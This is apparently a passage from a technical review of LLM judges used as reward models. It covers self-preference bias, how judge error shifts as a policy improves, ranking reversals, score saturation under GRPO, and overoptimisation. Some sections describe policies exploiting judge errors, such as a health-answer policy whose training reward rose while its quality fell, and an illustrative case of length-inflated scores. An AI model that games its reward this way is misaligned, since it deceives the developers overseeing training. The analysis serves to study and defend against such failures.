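Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but both large scores involve Gemini. The score shows that two judges disagree in favour of their own students, but not which judge is biased. If GPT-4o rated two students equally and Gemini gave its own student a 70% win rate, the score would be about 21% even though GPT-4o had no bias. The results in the table could therefore come from a strong preference in Gemini alone, or from a preference in all three judges if GPT-4o and Llama write so similarly that each also favours the other's student.

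The scores rose with the share of the training data that came from the judge's relative, and were highest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up repeated surface features, such as formatting. Developers often fine-tune a policy on AI-written answers before reinforcement learning, as Bai and colleagues did, so a policy could have some of this advantage before the judge gives it any rewards.

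These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to copy text rather than to raise the judge's score. A direct test would train the same policy twice by reinforcement learning, once with a related judge and once with an equally capable unrelated one, and ask people to compare the results. No such experiment seems to exist. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make training plateau and degenerate sooner, but they leave the test to future work.

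### Choosing a judge from another family

A judge from another model family is the obvious remedy for self-preference, provided it is good enough. On the coding benchmark, Gemma 3 12B wrongly passed 61% of the tests that unrelated models had failed, while GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests it had failed itself. Replacing GPT-5 with a small model from another family could easily make the reward worse. Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend checking how well a model performs a task before using it to judge that task.

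It is also hard to be sure that two models are unrelated, because companies seldom disclose all their training data and often train on other models' outputs. And if Wataoka and colleagues are right that judges score predictable text higher whoever wrote it, an unrelated judge will also favour a particular style. The policy would start further from that style, but training could still move it closer.

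### Mixed panels

A panel dilutes each member's preferences. If only one of five judges favours the policy, averaging their scores shrinks the bonus from that judge to a fifth. Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of the largest models from five families. On GPT-5's code, the ratio fell from about 20 for GPT-5 alone to 4.2 for the panel, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On simple instructions, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

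The panel's members shared some errors, so using a panel did not remove the bias. Even on criteria that every model had failed, the judges agreed more than chance would predict about which failures to mark as passes. When Pombal and colleagues compared nearly 2,500 possible panels, the members' accuracy mattered more for self-preference than the number of model families.

A panel can stay frozen only while every member remains available. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel. If a provider withdraws one member and the developers replace it, the panel's standard could shift even if the other members stay the same. It is probably better to leave out the policy's own model family from the start than to include it and rely on the other members to outvote it.

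### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned before judging, and fell further with models trained to reason at length. They did not test whether the judges had also become better at rejecting other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this and found that reasoning had inconsistent effects, and that in Qwen models it tended to increase self-preference.

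Pombal and colleagues' results suggest how both findings could be true. When they set Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort explicitly, even to "low", its accuracy on simple instructions rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The ratio compares errors on the judge's own outputs with errors on other models' outputs, so it can rise while both kinds of error become rarer. Reasoning is worth using if it makes the judge more accurate, but developers can't count on it to make the judge impartial.

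### Hiding the author and splitting the question

Developers should hide who wrote each answer, since labels alone can change scores and hiding them is easy. But this will not remove self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found the 1.22-position gap with the names hidden, and revealing them reduced it by 0.094 positions on average. Rewriting every answer in a common style goes further, but it adds another model that has to stay frozen, and it would erase any improvement in style that the training was meant to produce.

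The form of the question may matter more. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on simple instructions, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two outputs than when they scored one at a time or checked separate criteria. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also had judges compare two answers, but on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. They measured self-preference on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. Among the 20 models they studied, the more capable ones were no less biased.

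Developers who have downloaded a judge's weights can also try to correct this bias by altering the judge's internal activations while it reads. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) tested this and found that it was unreliable when the judge's own answer really was better. A correction that made a judge reject its own good answers would bias it against its own writing.

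## Does a fixed judge's bias stay constant as the policy improves?

A fixed judge's bias can change as the policy improves, because the bias is an average over a set of outputs and training changes those outputs. A pinned judge gives January's answers the same scores in June, but the policy's new answers in June have different strengths and mistakes, which the judge may rate more or less accurately. Developers therefore can't assume that a bias measured at the start of training will be the same at the end.

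### The bias formula

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, use three numbers to describe the problem. They assume that every output is either good or bad by the intended standard, and that the judge either accepts or rejects it. "Good" can mean a correct answer, a safe reply or a win over another model's answer. Let $b$ be the share of the policy's outputs that are good, $p$ the chance that the judge accepts a good output, and $q$ the chance that it rejects a bad one.

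The judge's score for the policy is the share of outputs it accepts. Good outputs that it rightly accepts make up $bp$ of the total, and bad outputs that it wrongly accepts make up $(1-b)(1-q)$, so the expected score is

$$S = bp + (1-b)(1-q)$$

Subtracting the true success rate $b$ gives the bias:

$$S - b = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)b$$

The first term counts bad outputs that the judge accepts, which raise the score, and the second counts good outputs that it rejects, which lower it. As the policy improves, there are fewer bad outputs to overrate and more good ones to underrate, so the bias moves downwards even if $p$ and $q$ never change.

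Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of good outputs ($p = 0.9$) and 80% of bad ones ($q = 0.8$). When half of the outputs are good, the judge's score is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, a bias of +0.05. When 90% are good, the score is 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.83, a bias of −0.07. The share of good outputs has risen by 40 percentage points, but the judge's score has risen by only 28.

The score can also be written as $S = (1-q) + (p+q-1)b$, which is a straight line in $b$. In the example, it runs from 0.2 for a policy that is always wrong to 0.9 for one that is always right. A score that levels off just below 0.9 could therefore mean the policy has almost no mistakes left. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias changes sign at $b = (1-q)/(2-p-q)$, which is two-thirds here. The judge overrates policies below that level and underrates those above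 it.

If $p$ and $q$ stay the same and the slope $p+q-1$ is positive, a better policy still gets a higher score. The slope also affects training, because it equals the difference between the average reward for a good output (0.9) and a bad one (0.2). That difference is 0.7, whereas a perfect judge would give a difference of 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, gives the same factor, $p+q-1$, for training methods that compare each output with the average of several outputs for the same prompt. If the slope were zero, the reward would contain no information about quality, and if it were negative, training would favour bad outputs.

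The same formula applies to people. Raters whose standards never drifted would also have a changing bias if they made both kinds of error.

### When the remaining mistakes are harder to spot

In practice $p$ and $q$ are averages too, so they can change with the outputs. Suppose a judge catches 95% of obvious mistakes and 35% of subtle ones. If three-quarters of a policy's bad outputs contain obvious mistakes and the rest contain subtle ones, then $q = 0.8$. If training removes obvious mistakes faster than subtle ones, until only a quarter of the remaining bad outputs contain obvious mistakes, $q$ falls to 0.5.

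With 90% of outputs good and $p$ still at 0.9, the score is now 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86, up from 0.83. A developer would see a gain of three points even though the success rate hasn't changed. The score can even rise while the policy gets worse. If the success rate fell from 90% to 87% while $q$ fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the score would still rise from 0.83 to about 0.85.

The fall in $q$ also shrinks the bias from −0.07 to −0.04, because the extra false acceptances offset more of the false rejections. A small average bias therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

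A fall in $q$ inflates the score more when more bad outputs are left. A drop of 0.3 in $q$ adds $0.3(1-b)$ to the score, which is 3 points when 90% of outputs are good and 15 points when half are. The inflation is therefore likely to be worst on hard prompts, where the policy still fails often.

There is good evidence that judges are less likely to catch mistakes made by stronger models. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without access to the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The study used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. The judge and the stronger model are both Qwen models, so family preference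 might explain part of the gap, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

The researchers attribute this to strong models' wrong solutions, which tend to be internally consistent. A strong model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, whereas weak models more often contradict themselves. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar result for newer judges on difficult maths problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at identifying errors in solutions by Claude, the weakest of the three, than in solutions by the other two.

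Whether $p$ rises or falls is harder to predict. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, judges were slightly more likely to accept right answers from stronger models but less likely to accept right answers to harder problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. A policy that learns to solve harder problems could therefore lower the average $p$, even if the judge treats each problem as before. If a judge accepted 99% of right answers to easy problems and 60% of right answers to hard ones, $p$ would be 0.99 for a policy that solved only the easy half and about 0.80 for one that solved everything.

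Most of this evidence compares different models, not successive versions of one policy. Gupta and Joshi point out that researchers have measured nearly all such error rates on fixed sets of outputs, whereas a judge used in training faces outputs that keep changing. They cite one fixed reward model for scoring reasoning steps that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeded. $q$ probably falls during a long training run, but how far will depend on the judge, the policy and the task.

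### Why this is not drift

In the example with obvious and subtle mistakes, the judge did not drift. It was as likely to catch each kind of mistake at the end as at the beginning. Its average error changed because the policy made a different mixture of mistakes.

Rescoring an anchor set from January would not reveal the problem, because the judge's bias on those saved outputs would be the same as before. Developers need human labels on the policy's current outputs to find out how accurate the judge is now. Freezing the judge still helps, because a rise in the score can't mean that the judge has become more lenient. It could mean that the policy has improved or that its mistakes have become harder to spot.

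### How a judge can rank better models lower

If a judge's errors depend on which model it is judging, it can get the ranking wrong as well as the scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that the order reverses completely in one extreme case.

Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and 80 of those answers are right. Models A and B both answer those 80 questions correctly. Model A also gets 5 of the other 20 right and Model B gets 15, so their true accuracies are 85% and 95%. Both models get marks for the 80 questions. On the other 20 the key is wrong, so a model gets a mark only if it makes the same mistake as the judge. Model A does so 15 times and Model B 5 times, so the judge gives Model A 95% and Model B 85%.

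In the formula, $q$ is zero because these models make only mistakes that the judge also makes. The judge accepts all of their wrong answers but only 94% of Model A's right answers and 84% of Model B's. The slope $p+q-1$ is therefore negative, so training on these verdicts would push a policy towards the judge's mistakes. A policy that started as an exact copy of the judge would score 100%, and every question it learned to answer correctly would lower its score.

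This case is extreme because it assumes that the models get every question right that the judge gets right, that each question has only two possible answers, and that the judge can't recognise an answer better than its own.

The assumption about overlapping right answers has some support. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research on image and text classifiers and similar systems, which found that a better classifier is usually better case by case. If the models' errors were instead independent of the judge's, the judge would give Model A 71% and Model B 77%, which ranks them correctly but understates the gap between them.

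With more than two possible answers, a model and a judge can both be wrong but choose different answers. Suppose there are four options, and the models' wrong answers on those 20 questions are spread evenly over the three wrong options. Model A would then score 85% and Model B about 82%. The order is still reversed, but the gap shrinks from ten points to about three.

Judges used in training usually read a whole answer instead of checking it against a key. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, which makes them behave partly like a faulty answer key. On hard problems, 39.1% of their wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. Judges may still recognise a good answer that they could not have written.

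Dorner and colleagues illustrate the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. They used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, to mark Claude Sonnet and versions of it made 5 and 10 points more accurate by correcting some of its wrong answers. The improved versions ranked below the original. In a more realistic test, they used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct, to mark the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. This scrambled the ranking but did not fully reverse it. Llama was one of the ten, so it scored 100% against its own answers.

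A less accurate judge can rank models better. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. Its errors didn't depend on which model it was judging, so they lowered the good models' scores and narrowed the gaps between models but left the MMLU ranking almost intact.

### A real reversal

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal in ordinary use of a judge. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and two larger models judged their reasoning. The table gives the results for one judge, Mistral Large.

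| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Judge's score | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Right answers accepted ($p$) | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected ($q$) | 34.8% | 39.5% |

Gemma was 4.8 points better, but the judge scored it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored it 11.5 points behind, even though a preference for its own model family should have helped Gemma.

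Most of the reversal came from $p$, because the judge wrongly rejected a quarter of Gemma's right answers and almost none of Qwen's. The wording of the task may have contributed. The judges saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. A model that gave the right answer after thin reasoning could fail that test.

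On engineering questions, Gemma 4 31B rejected about half of each model's correct answers, yet it estimated the gap between the models almost exactly. It underrated both by a similar amount, so the biases cancelled out, which Fiedler calls luck.

### What an agreement rate guarantees

Developers often choose a judge by how often it agrees with human verdicts. If the human verdicts represent the intended standard, the agreement rate is

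$$r = bp + (1-b)q$$

The judge is then wrong on a share $1-r$ of the outputs, but $r$ does not show which way the errors go. The score could be anywhere from $1-r$ too high, if all the errors are false acceptances, to $1-r$ too low, if they are all false rejections.

In the worst case, a judge with agreement rate $r$ overrates the weaker of two models by $1-r$ and underrates the stronger by $1-r$. Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the models' true scores are more than $2(1-r)$ apart. With 85% agreement, the figure they give for GPT-4 and human experts on MT-Bench, the gap would have to exceed 30 points. For example, the judge could give 75% to a model whose true score is 60%, and 70% to one whose true score is 85%. PaLM 2 Large, the main judge in the RLAIF experiments, matched human preferences on 78% of summary pairs, so its guarantee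 would cover only policies whose win rates were more than 44 points apart.

Leading models often differ by only a few points, and so do neighbouring checkpoints of one policy. To guarantee a correct ranking of two policies that are two points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

This is a worst case, and judges usually do much better because some of their errors cancel. In the first worked example, the judge disagrees with the intended standard on about 13% of outputs when $b$ is two-thirds, but it has no bias. The simulated judge with 60% accuracy would have almost no guarantee by this measure, but it ranked the models nearly perfectly. A high agreement rate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct ranking.

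Agreement can also rise when the judge has become less useful. In the worked example, agreement is 85% when half of the outputs are good and $q = 0.8$. It is 86% when 90% are good and $q$ has fallen to 0.5, although the judge now misses half of the bad outputs instead of a fifth. A judge that accepted everything would reach 90% agreement on the same policy. Developers can detect these failures by measuring $p$ and $q$ separately, since a judge that accepted everything would have a $q$ of zero.

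### Correcting the score

If developers know $p$ and $q$, they can work backwards from the judge's score to the true success rate:

$$b = \frac{S + q - 1}{p + q - 1}$$

With $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.8$ and a score of 0.83, the correction gives 0.63 / 0.7 = 0.9, the true success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works when the policy's success rate changes, as long as $p$ and $q$ stay the same.

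If they do change, an old correction can increase the error. Suppose $q$ has fallen to 0.5 and the score has risen to 0.86, but the developers still use the old $q$ of 0.8. The formula then gives a success rate of about 94%. The correction turns a false gain of three points in the raw score into one of more than four, because dividing by the slope magnifies the error.

The effect was much larger in Fiedler's biology test. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the error rates measured on Qwen, Gemma's false deficit with Mistral Large as the judge grew from 12.7 points to 33.0. Using each model's own error rates removed the deficit but made the estimate too uncertain to be useful. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the formula divided by a number close to zero.

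*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a judge accepts wrong answers on the evaluated model's own mistakes, rather than on artificial mistakes or those of other models. For a policy in training, this means collecting new human labels as its mistakes change. Dorner and colleagues prove that once the policy is as good as the judge, using the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

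## Can a fixed judge still tell good from better as answers improve?

As a policy improves, a fixed judge can become less useful in two ways. It can pick the wrong answer more often when both are strong, so that training reinforces the worse one. It can also give nearly every answer the top score, and the policy can't learn which of two answers is better when their scores are identical.

### The shelf-life study

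In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each model attempted a set of olympiad-style maths problems 20 times. The weak models solved 17% to 26% of the problems per attempt, and the strong models 42% to 50%. The researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so a judge could not score well by recognising a better model's style. A judge got credit only if it chose the correct answer both times when the pair was shown in each order, which random guessing would achieve about 25% of the time.

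The judges were two downloadable models with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion. The researchers trained each in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the model to copy GPT-4o's explanations that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to favour those explanations over ones that reached the wrong verdict. The third method combined both. The table shows the change in each judge's accuracy, in percentage points, between judging weak models' answers and judging strong models' answers. The "prompt only" column is for the same models without training as judges.

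| Judge | Prompt only | SFT | DPO | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.0 | −4.1 | −5.5 | −3.2 |
| Ministral-8B | −4.7 | −4.0 | −1.6 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-24B | −2.7 | −0.9 | −3.2 | −6.2 |

All nine trained judges lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The judge that had been most accurate on the weak models' answers lost the most, falling from 71.4% to 65.2%. Both test sets used the same problems, so harder problems don't explain the losses. On MMLU-Pro, where the questions depend more on knowledge, the losses were only 0.1 to 1.8 points.

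The strong models' answers were harder for these models to judge. On the maths problems, untrained models lost 3.5 points of accuracy on average and trained judges lost 3.6, so outdated training data does not explain most of the drop. Retraining still helped, and a developer who keeps the old judge frozen gives up that improvement. When Singh and colleagues trained new judges on strong models' answers, the new judges were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than the old ones. Eight of the nine new judges were also more accurate on strong models' answers than on weak ones.

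The new judges also worked well on old answers. Their accuracy on the weak models' answers ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of judges trained on such answers. Developers could therefore use a new judge to rescore saved outputs without losing much accuracy.

Giving the old judges extra training on strong models' answers was less effective than retraining them from scratch. With DPO, the only recipe tested this way, extra training raised accuracy on those answers by 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral and 0 for Ministral, compared with 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3 for training from scratch.

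### Do prompted frontier judges lose accuracy too?

Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on the latest frontier models. The closest test is *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which gave five prompted judges pairs of answers written by GPT-4o and then pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model at the time. All five did worse on Claude's pairs, by 0.9 to 19.5 points, and the largest drop was for Claude itself. The two sets used different questions, and Claude's pairs came from questions that were hard for Claude, because each pair needed one right and one wrong answer from the same model. The drops may therefore partly reflect harder questions, not just better answers.

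Newer judges differ greatly in accuracy. *Hard2Verify* tested 23 prompted judges on individual steps of olympiad-level solutions. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of incorrect steps rejected. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The weakest judges scored poorly because they accepted nearly every step. Even GPT-5 missed more errors in solutions written by stronger models.

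### When every answer gets the same score

Many developers now train policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the training software compares each score with the rest of the group. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, give the formula for an answer's "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

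Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the mean score in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If four answers score 6, 7, 7 and 8, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. But if all four score 9, every score equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the scores, however good the answers are.

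Scores that are close but not equal cause a different problem. The formula divides by the spread, so scores of 9.0, 9.1, 9.1 and 9.2 also give advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. This helps if the small differences are real, but if they are noise, training pushes the policy just as hard in a random direction.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures lost signal by the share of pairs within a group that have tied scores and by the share of groups in which every score is the same. In its example, six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are tied, but the group still has some signal. The advantages are about 0.5 for each of the six, −0.3 for the seventh and −2.6 for the last. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but doesn't learn which of the top six is best.

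With pass-or-fail scores, the training signal disappears quickly as the policy improves, because a group provides no signal when all its answers get the same score. Suppose each group has eight answers, all with the same chance of passing. At a 50% pass rate, all eight get the same score in fewer than 1% of groups. At 90%, this happens in 43% of groups, at 95% in 66%, and at 99% in 92%. By then, most of the computing power spent on generating and judging answers is wasted.

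*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found this kind of saturation in training with written criteria. When all the answers in a group got the same score, it was almost always because every answer met every criterion. Saturation can also come from a lenient judge. *GRRM* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 often gave the maximum score when they rated translations one at a time. A flat, high average could mean that the policy's answers now meet every criterion in the rubric, or that the judge is missing differences the rubric should capture. Having people compare some of the tied answers would help show which is happening.

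Combining the judge with an automatic test doesn't solve the problem. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a judge's score for reasoning with whether the reasoning led to success. If the judge gives every piece of reasoning in a group the same score, only the success rate determines their ranking. The policy then learns nothing from the judge's scores, though running the judge still takes compute.

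### Why a win rate flattens

Developers can also have the judge compare each answer with one from a fixed opponent, such as an older model. This avoids a crowded ten-point scale, but a win rate can't go above 100%. If $\Delta$ is the policy's lead over the opponent, the win rate is $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, and a small improvement in $\Delta$ raises it in proportion to

$$\frac{dp}{d\Delta} = p(1-p)$$

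This slope is 0.25 at a 50% win rate and 0.0475 at 95%, about a fifth as large. An improvement of 0.1 in $\Delta$ would raise a win rate of 50% to 52.5%, but a win rate of 95% only to about 95.5%. The random error in the measured win rate also shrinks near 95%, but not as fast as the slope does. Detecting the same improvement therefore takes about five times as many comparisons at 95% as at 50%.

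A flattening win rate is therefore not evidence that the policy has stopped improving. Developers can convert win rates to log-odds, which removes the flattening and recovers $\Delta$. This works only if the judge rarely errs, because its errors also cap the measured win rate.

### Stronger opponents

A fixed judge can hold answers to a higher standard if the opponent they are compared with gets stronger. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B as the judge and a policy that started from Qwen2.5-7B. The policy competed against three stronger models, and each of its answers earned a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

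The researchers chose opponents by Elo rating, a system from chess in which the expected win rate depends on the difference between two ratings:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R_{\text{policy}})/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected win rate of 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. The policy's rating rose when it won more often than expected. Its chance of meeting each opponent was proportional to $\exp(-|R_{\text{policy}} - R_{\text{opponent}}|/T)$, where $T$ controls how strongly the system favours close matches. The opponents were rated 1400, 1700 and 2000. With $T = 200$, the policy would meet the weakest opponent 79% of the time at its starting rating of 1350, and the strongest 79% of the time at a rating of 2000.

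The table compares this method with fixed opponents after 500 training steps. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the win rate on general instructions, with and without a correction for length. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

| Opponent during training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.4% | 33.6% | 7.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B throughout | 48.2% | 35.8% | 7.99 |
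| Qwen2.5-32B throughout | 51.2% | 35.6% | 7.89 |
| Qwen3-8B throughout | 46.5% | 34.3% | 7.86 |
| Changing opponents | 51.2% | 38.0% | 7.82 |

Changing opponents tied with the best fixed opponent on raw win rate and did best after the length correction, but came last of the four methods on MT-Bench. A conventional reward model, which scored each answer separately, reached a length-corrected win rate of 37.4%. Changing opponents therefore helped modestly at best.

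It could also go wrong later in training. With $T = 20$, the policy ended up facing only Qwen3-8B, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 50.8% to 43.6% by step 900. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a decline in Qwen3-8B, but they had generated all the opponents' answers in advance, so the opponent could not have changed. The decline they cite is in the MT-Bench score of a policy trained only against Qwen3-8B. Long training against one opponent seems more likely to have taught the policy habits that the judge rewarded but that didn't help on the benchmarks, though the experiment didn't test this.

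A stronger opponent keeps the win rate near 50%, where it is most sensitive, but it also gives the judge closer pairs to compare. Zhao and colleagues checked their judge on creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5. When two texts were one point apart, the judge picked the better one only 55.1% of the time. A text one point better than its opponent would therefore win 55.1% of the time, and a text one point worse would win 44.9%. The average difference in reward is about 0.10, compared with 1 for a perfect judge, and choosing a better-matched opponent can't recover the other 90%.

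Changing opponents also makes progress harder to track, because the opponent behind a 50% win rate in June may be much stronger than the one in January. Elo ratings are meant to account for this, but Zhao and colleagues set each opponent's initial rating based on its size and estimated ability, so the policy's rating depends on those guesses. Developers could avoid the problem by also comparing every version of the policy with the same stored set of answers.

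### Harder prompts and finer scales

Harder prompts can also restore the differences between scores. If developers replace prompts that the policy passes 95% of the time with ones it passes half the time, the share of groups of eight answers that give no signal falls from 66% to less than 1%. But the judge may be less reliable on the new prompts. Singh and colleagues' judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on maths problems outside their training data than on new answers to familiar problems. Zhou and colleagues found that judges' balanced accuracy on hard maths problems levelled off at about 65%, even for judges that were better at solving problems.

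A finer scale can separate answers that used to tie. *ARBOR* (2026) trained search agents, models that look up information to answer questions, and added rubric scores to a reward based on the final answer. The added scores created differences in 32% to 42% of the groups whose attempts had all received equal rewards. They helped most when every attempt had failed, because the more promising searches could still earn a higher reward. This is useful for hard prompts, but a successful policy has the opposite problem, since its attempts tie when they all succeed.

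When every answer passes a criterion, *RuACT* (2026) has a model propose narrower versions and keeps up to three that only some of the current answers pass. The original and new criteria split the original's weight, so the topic doesn't count for more overall. However, adding criteria as the policy improves changes the rubric, so the judge is no longer frozen. Developers could write the finer criteria before training begins, but they would have to predict how good answers will differ from even better ones.

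A judge can also score all the answers in a group together. In *GRRM*'s tests, this produced less saturation than scoring them one at a time. But each score then depends on the other answers in the prompt, so it can't serve as a stable measure of progress from month to month.

More varied scores aren't necessarily more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues' judge rated the creative writing one text at a time, it gave each of the five marks at least 12% of the time, but its scores explained only 0.3% of the variation in the experts' ratings. Before adopting a finer scale, developers should check that people agree with the new distinctions.

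### Is judging easier than producing?

If checking an answer is easier than writing one, a weaker judge could supervise a stronger policy. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Programs can check formal proofs and test code with similar reliability. For AI judges that read ordinary text, the evidence supports the argument best in mathematics, and only for judges that are fairly good at mathematics themselves.

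Tan and colleagues compared how well four models judged pairs of answers with how well they solved the same problems. In maths, GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 75% of pairs but solved only 59% of the problems. In coding, it judged 60% of pairs correctly but solved 74% of the problems. All four models were better at judging than solving in maths and worse in coding, and their overall judging and solving scores were usually close. The models date from 2024, and the samples were small, with 56 problems in maths and 42 in coding.

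*Hard2Verify* found that when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the steps in their own solutions, they usually judged a larger share correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because if 60% of the steps are right, a judge that accepts every step is correct 60% of the time. A judge does better than that if it rejects more bad steps than good ones. Each model also judged only its own work in this comparison, so it can't show that a weaker judge would be good enough. Across the 23 prompted judges, those that were worse at solving hard problems generally caught fewer errors.

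Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that models are not automatically better at checking written proofs than at producing them. Models trained to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. The researchers had to train a verifier on mathematicians' scores, and they kept improving it as the proof-writing model improved.

They also found that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. A fixed judge can therefore become more demanding by reading the same proof many times. If it notices a subtle flaw on 10% of readings, and the readings are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 readings will find it. More readings also produce more false alarms, so Shao and colleagues had a model review each reported flaw when they labelled proofs automatically. A majority vote would lose the benefit, since most readings miss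 the flaw. That may be why *Hard2Verify* found little gain from majority votes over up to 16 quick readings by gpt-oss-20B, while letting it reason for longer helped considerably. Developers who want a constant standard need to fix the number of readings and the reasoning effort from the start.

For factual questions, checking an answer may require the same knowledge as giving one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that they were better at checking facts than recalling them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It also cites earlier research that found no such advantage for Qwen-2 models on a benchmark of real factual questions. A judge that can look facts up might do better than one that relies on memory.

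Even an inaccurate judge can be useful if its errors are random. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated a judge that picks the best of many answers. When the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, it achieved about half of a perfect judge's gain, even with 4,096 answers to choose from.

The correlation can fall as answers become more alike in quality, though. Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation of the answers' quality shrinks from 2 to 0.5, the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.45. The gain from choosing the judge's top-rated answer then falls by a factor of eight, compared with four for a perfect judge.

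Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong maths answers. When the answers came from strong models, the weaker judge did almost as well as the stronger one, because neither helped much. Filtering raised those models' success rates by at most about 10 percentage points. A developer who finds that a weak judge matches a strong one should therefore check whether either is catching mistakes.

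The argument is weakest for open-ended answers, where a policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer health questions, with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini scoring its answers against a rubric. The training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges, including GPT-5.5, fell. The smaller judges sometimes gave high marks for information that was missing from the answer. They made enough mistakes to reward a policy that was getting worse, even though checking whether an answer contains a required piece of advice should be much easier than giving good medical advice.

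## Should the judge be updated during training?

Long training against one fixed scorer can make a policy's answers worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It happens because training reinforces whatever earns a high score, even when the score is wrong. If the scorer overrates length or a confident style, the policy's answers will become longer or more confident. Developers can update the scorer to correct such errors, but then the standard changes during training, which is what freezing was supposed to prevent.

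### How overoptimisation works

Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length $w$, in hundreds of words, and 300 words is ideal:

$$q = 7 - \frac{(w-3)^2}{4}$$

The scorer measures quality correctly but adds a point for every hundred words. A policy starts with 100-word answers, which have a quality of 6 and a score of 7. Training lengthens the answers, and at 300 words the quality is 7 and the score is 10. But the score keeps rising until 500 words, where it is 11 and quality is back to 6. A developer who saw only the score would think the policy had improved throughout.

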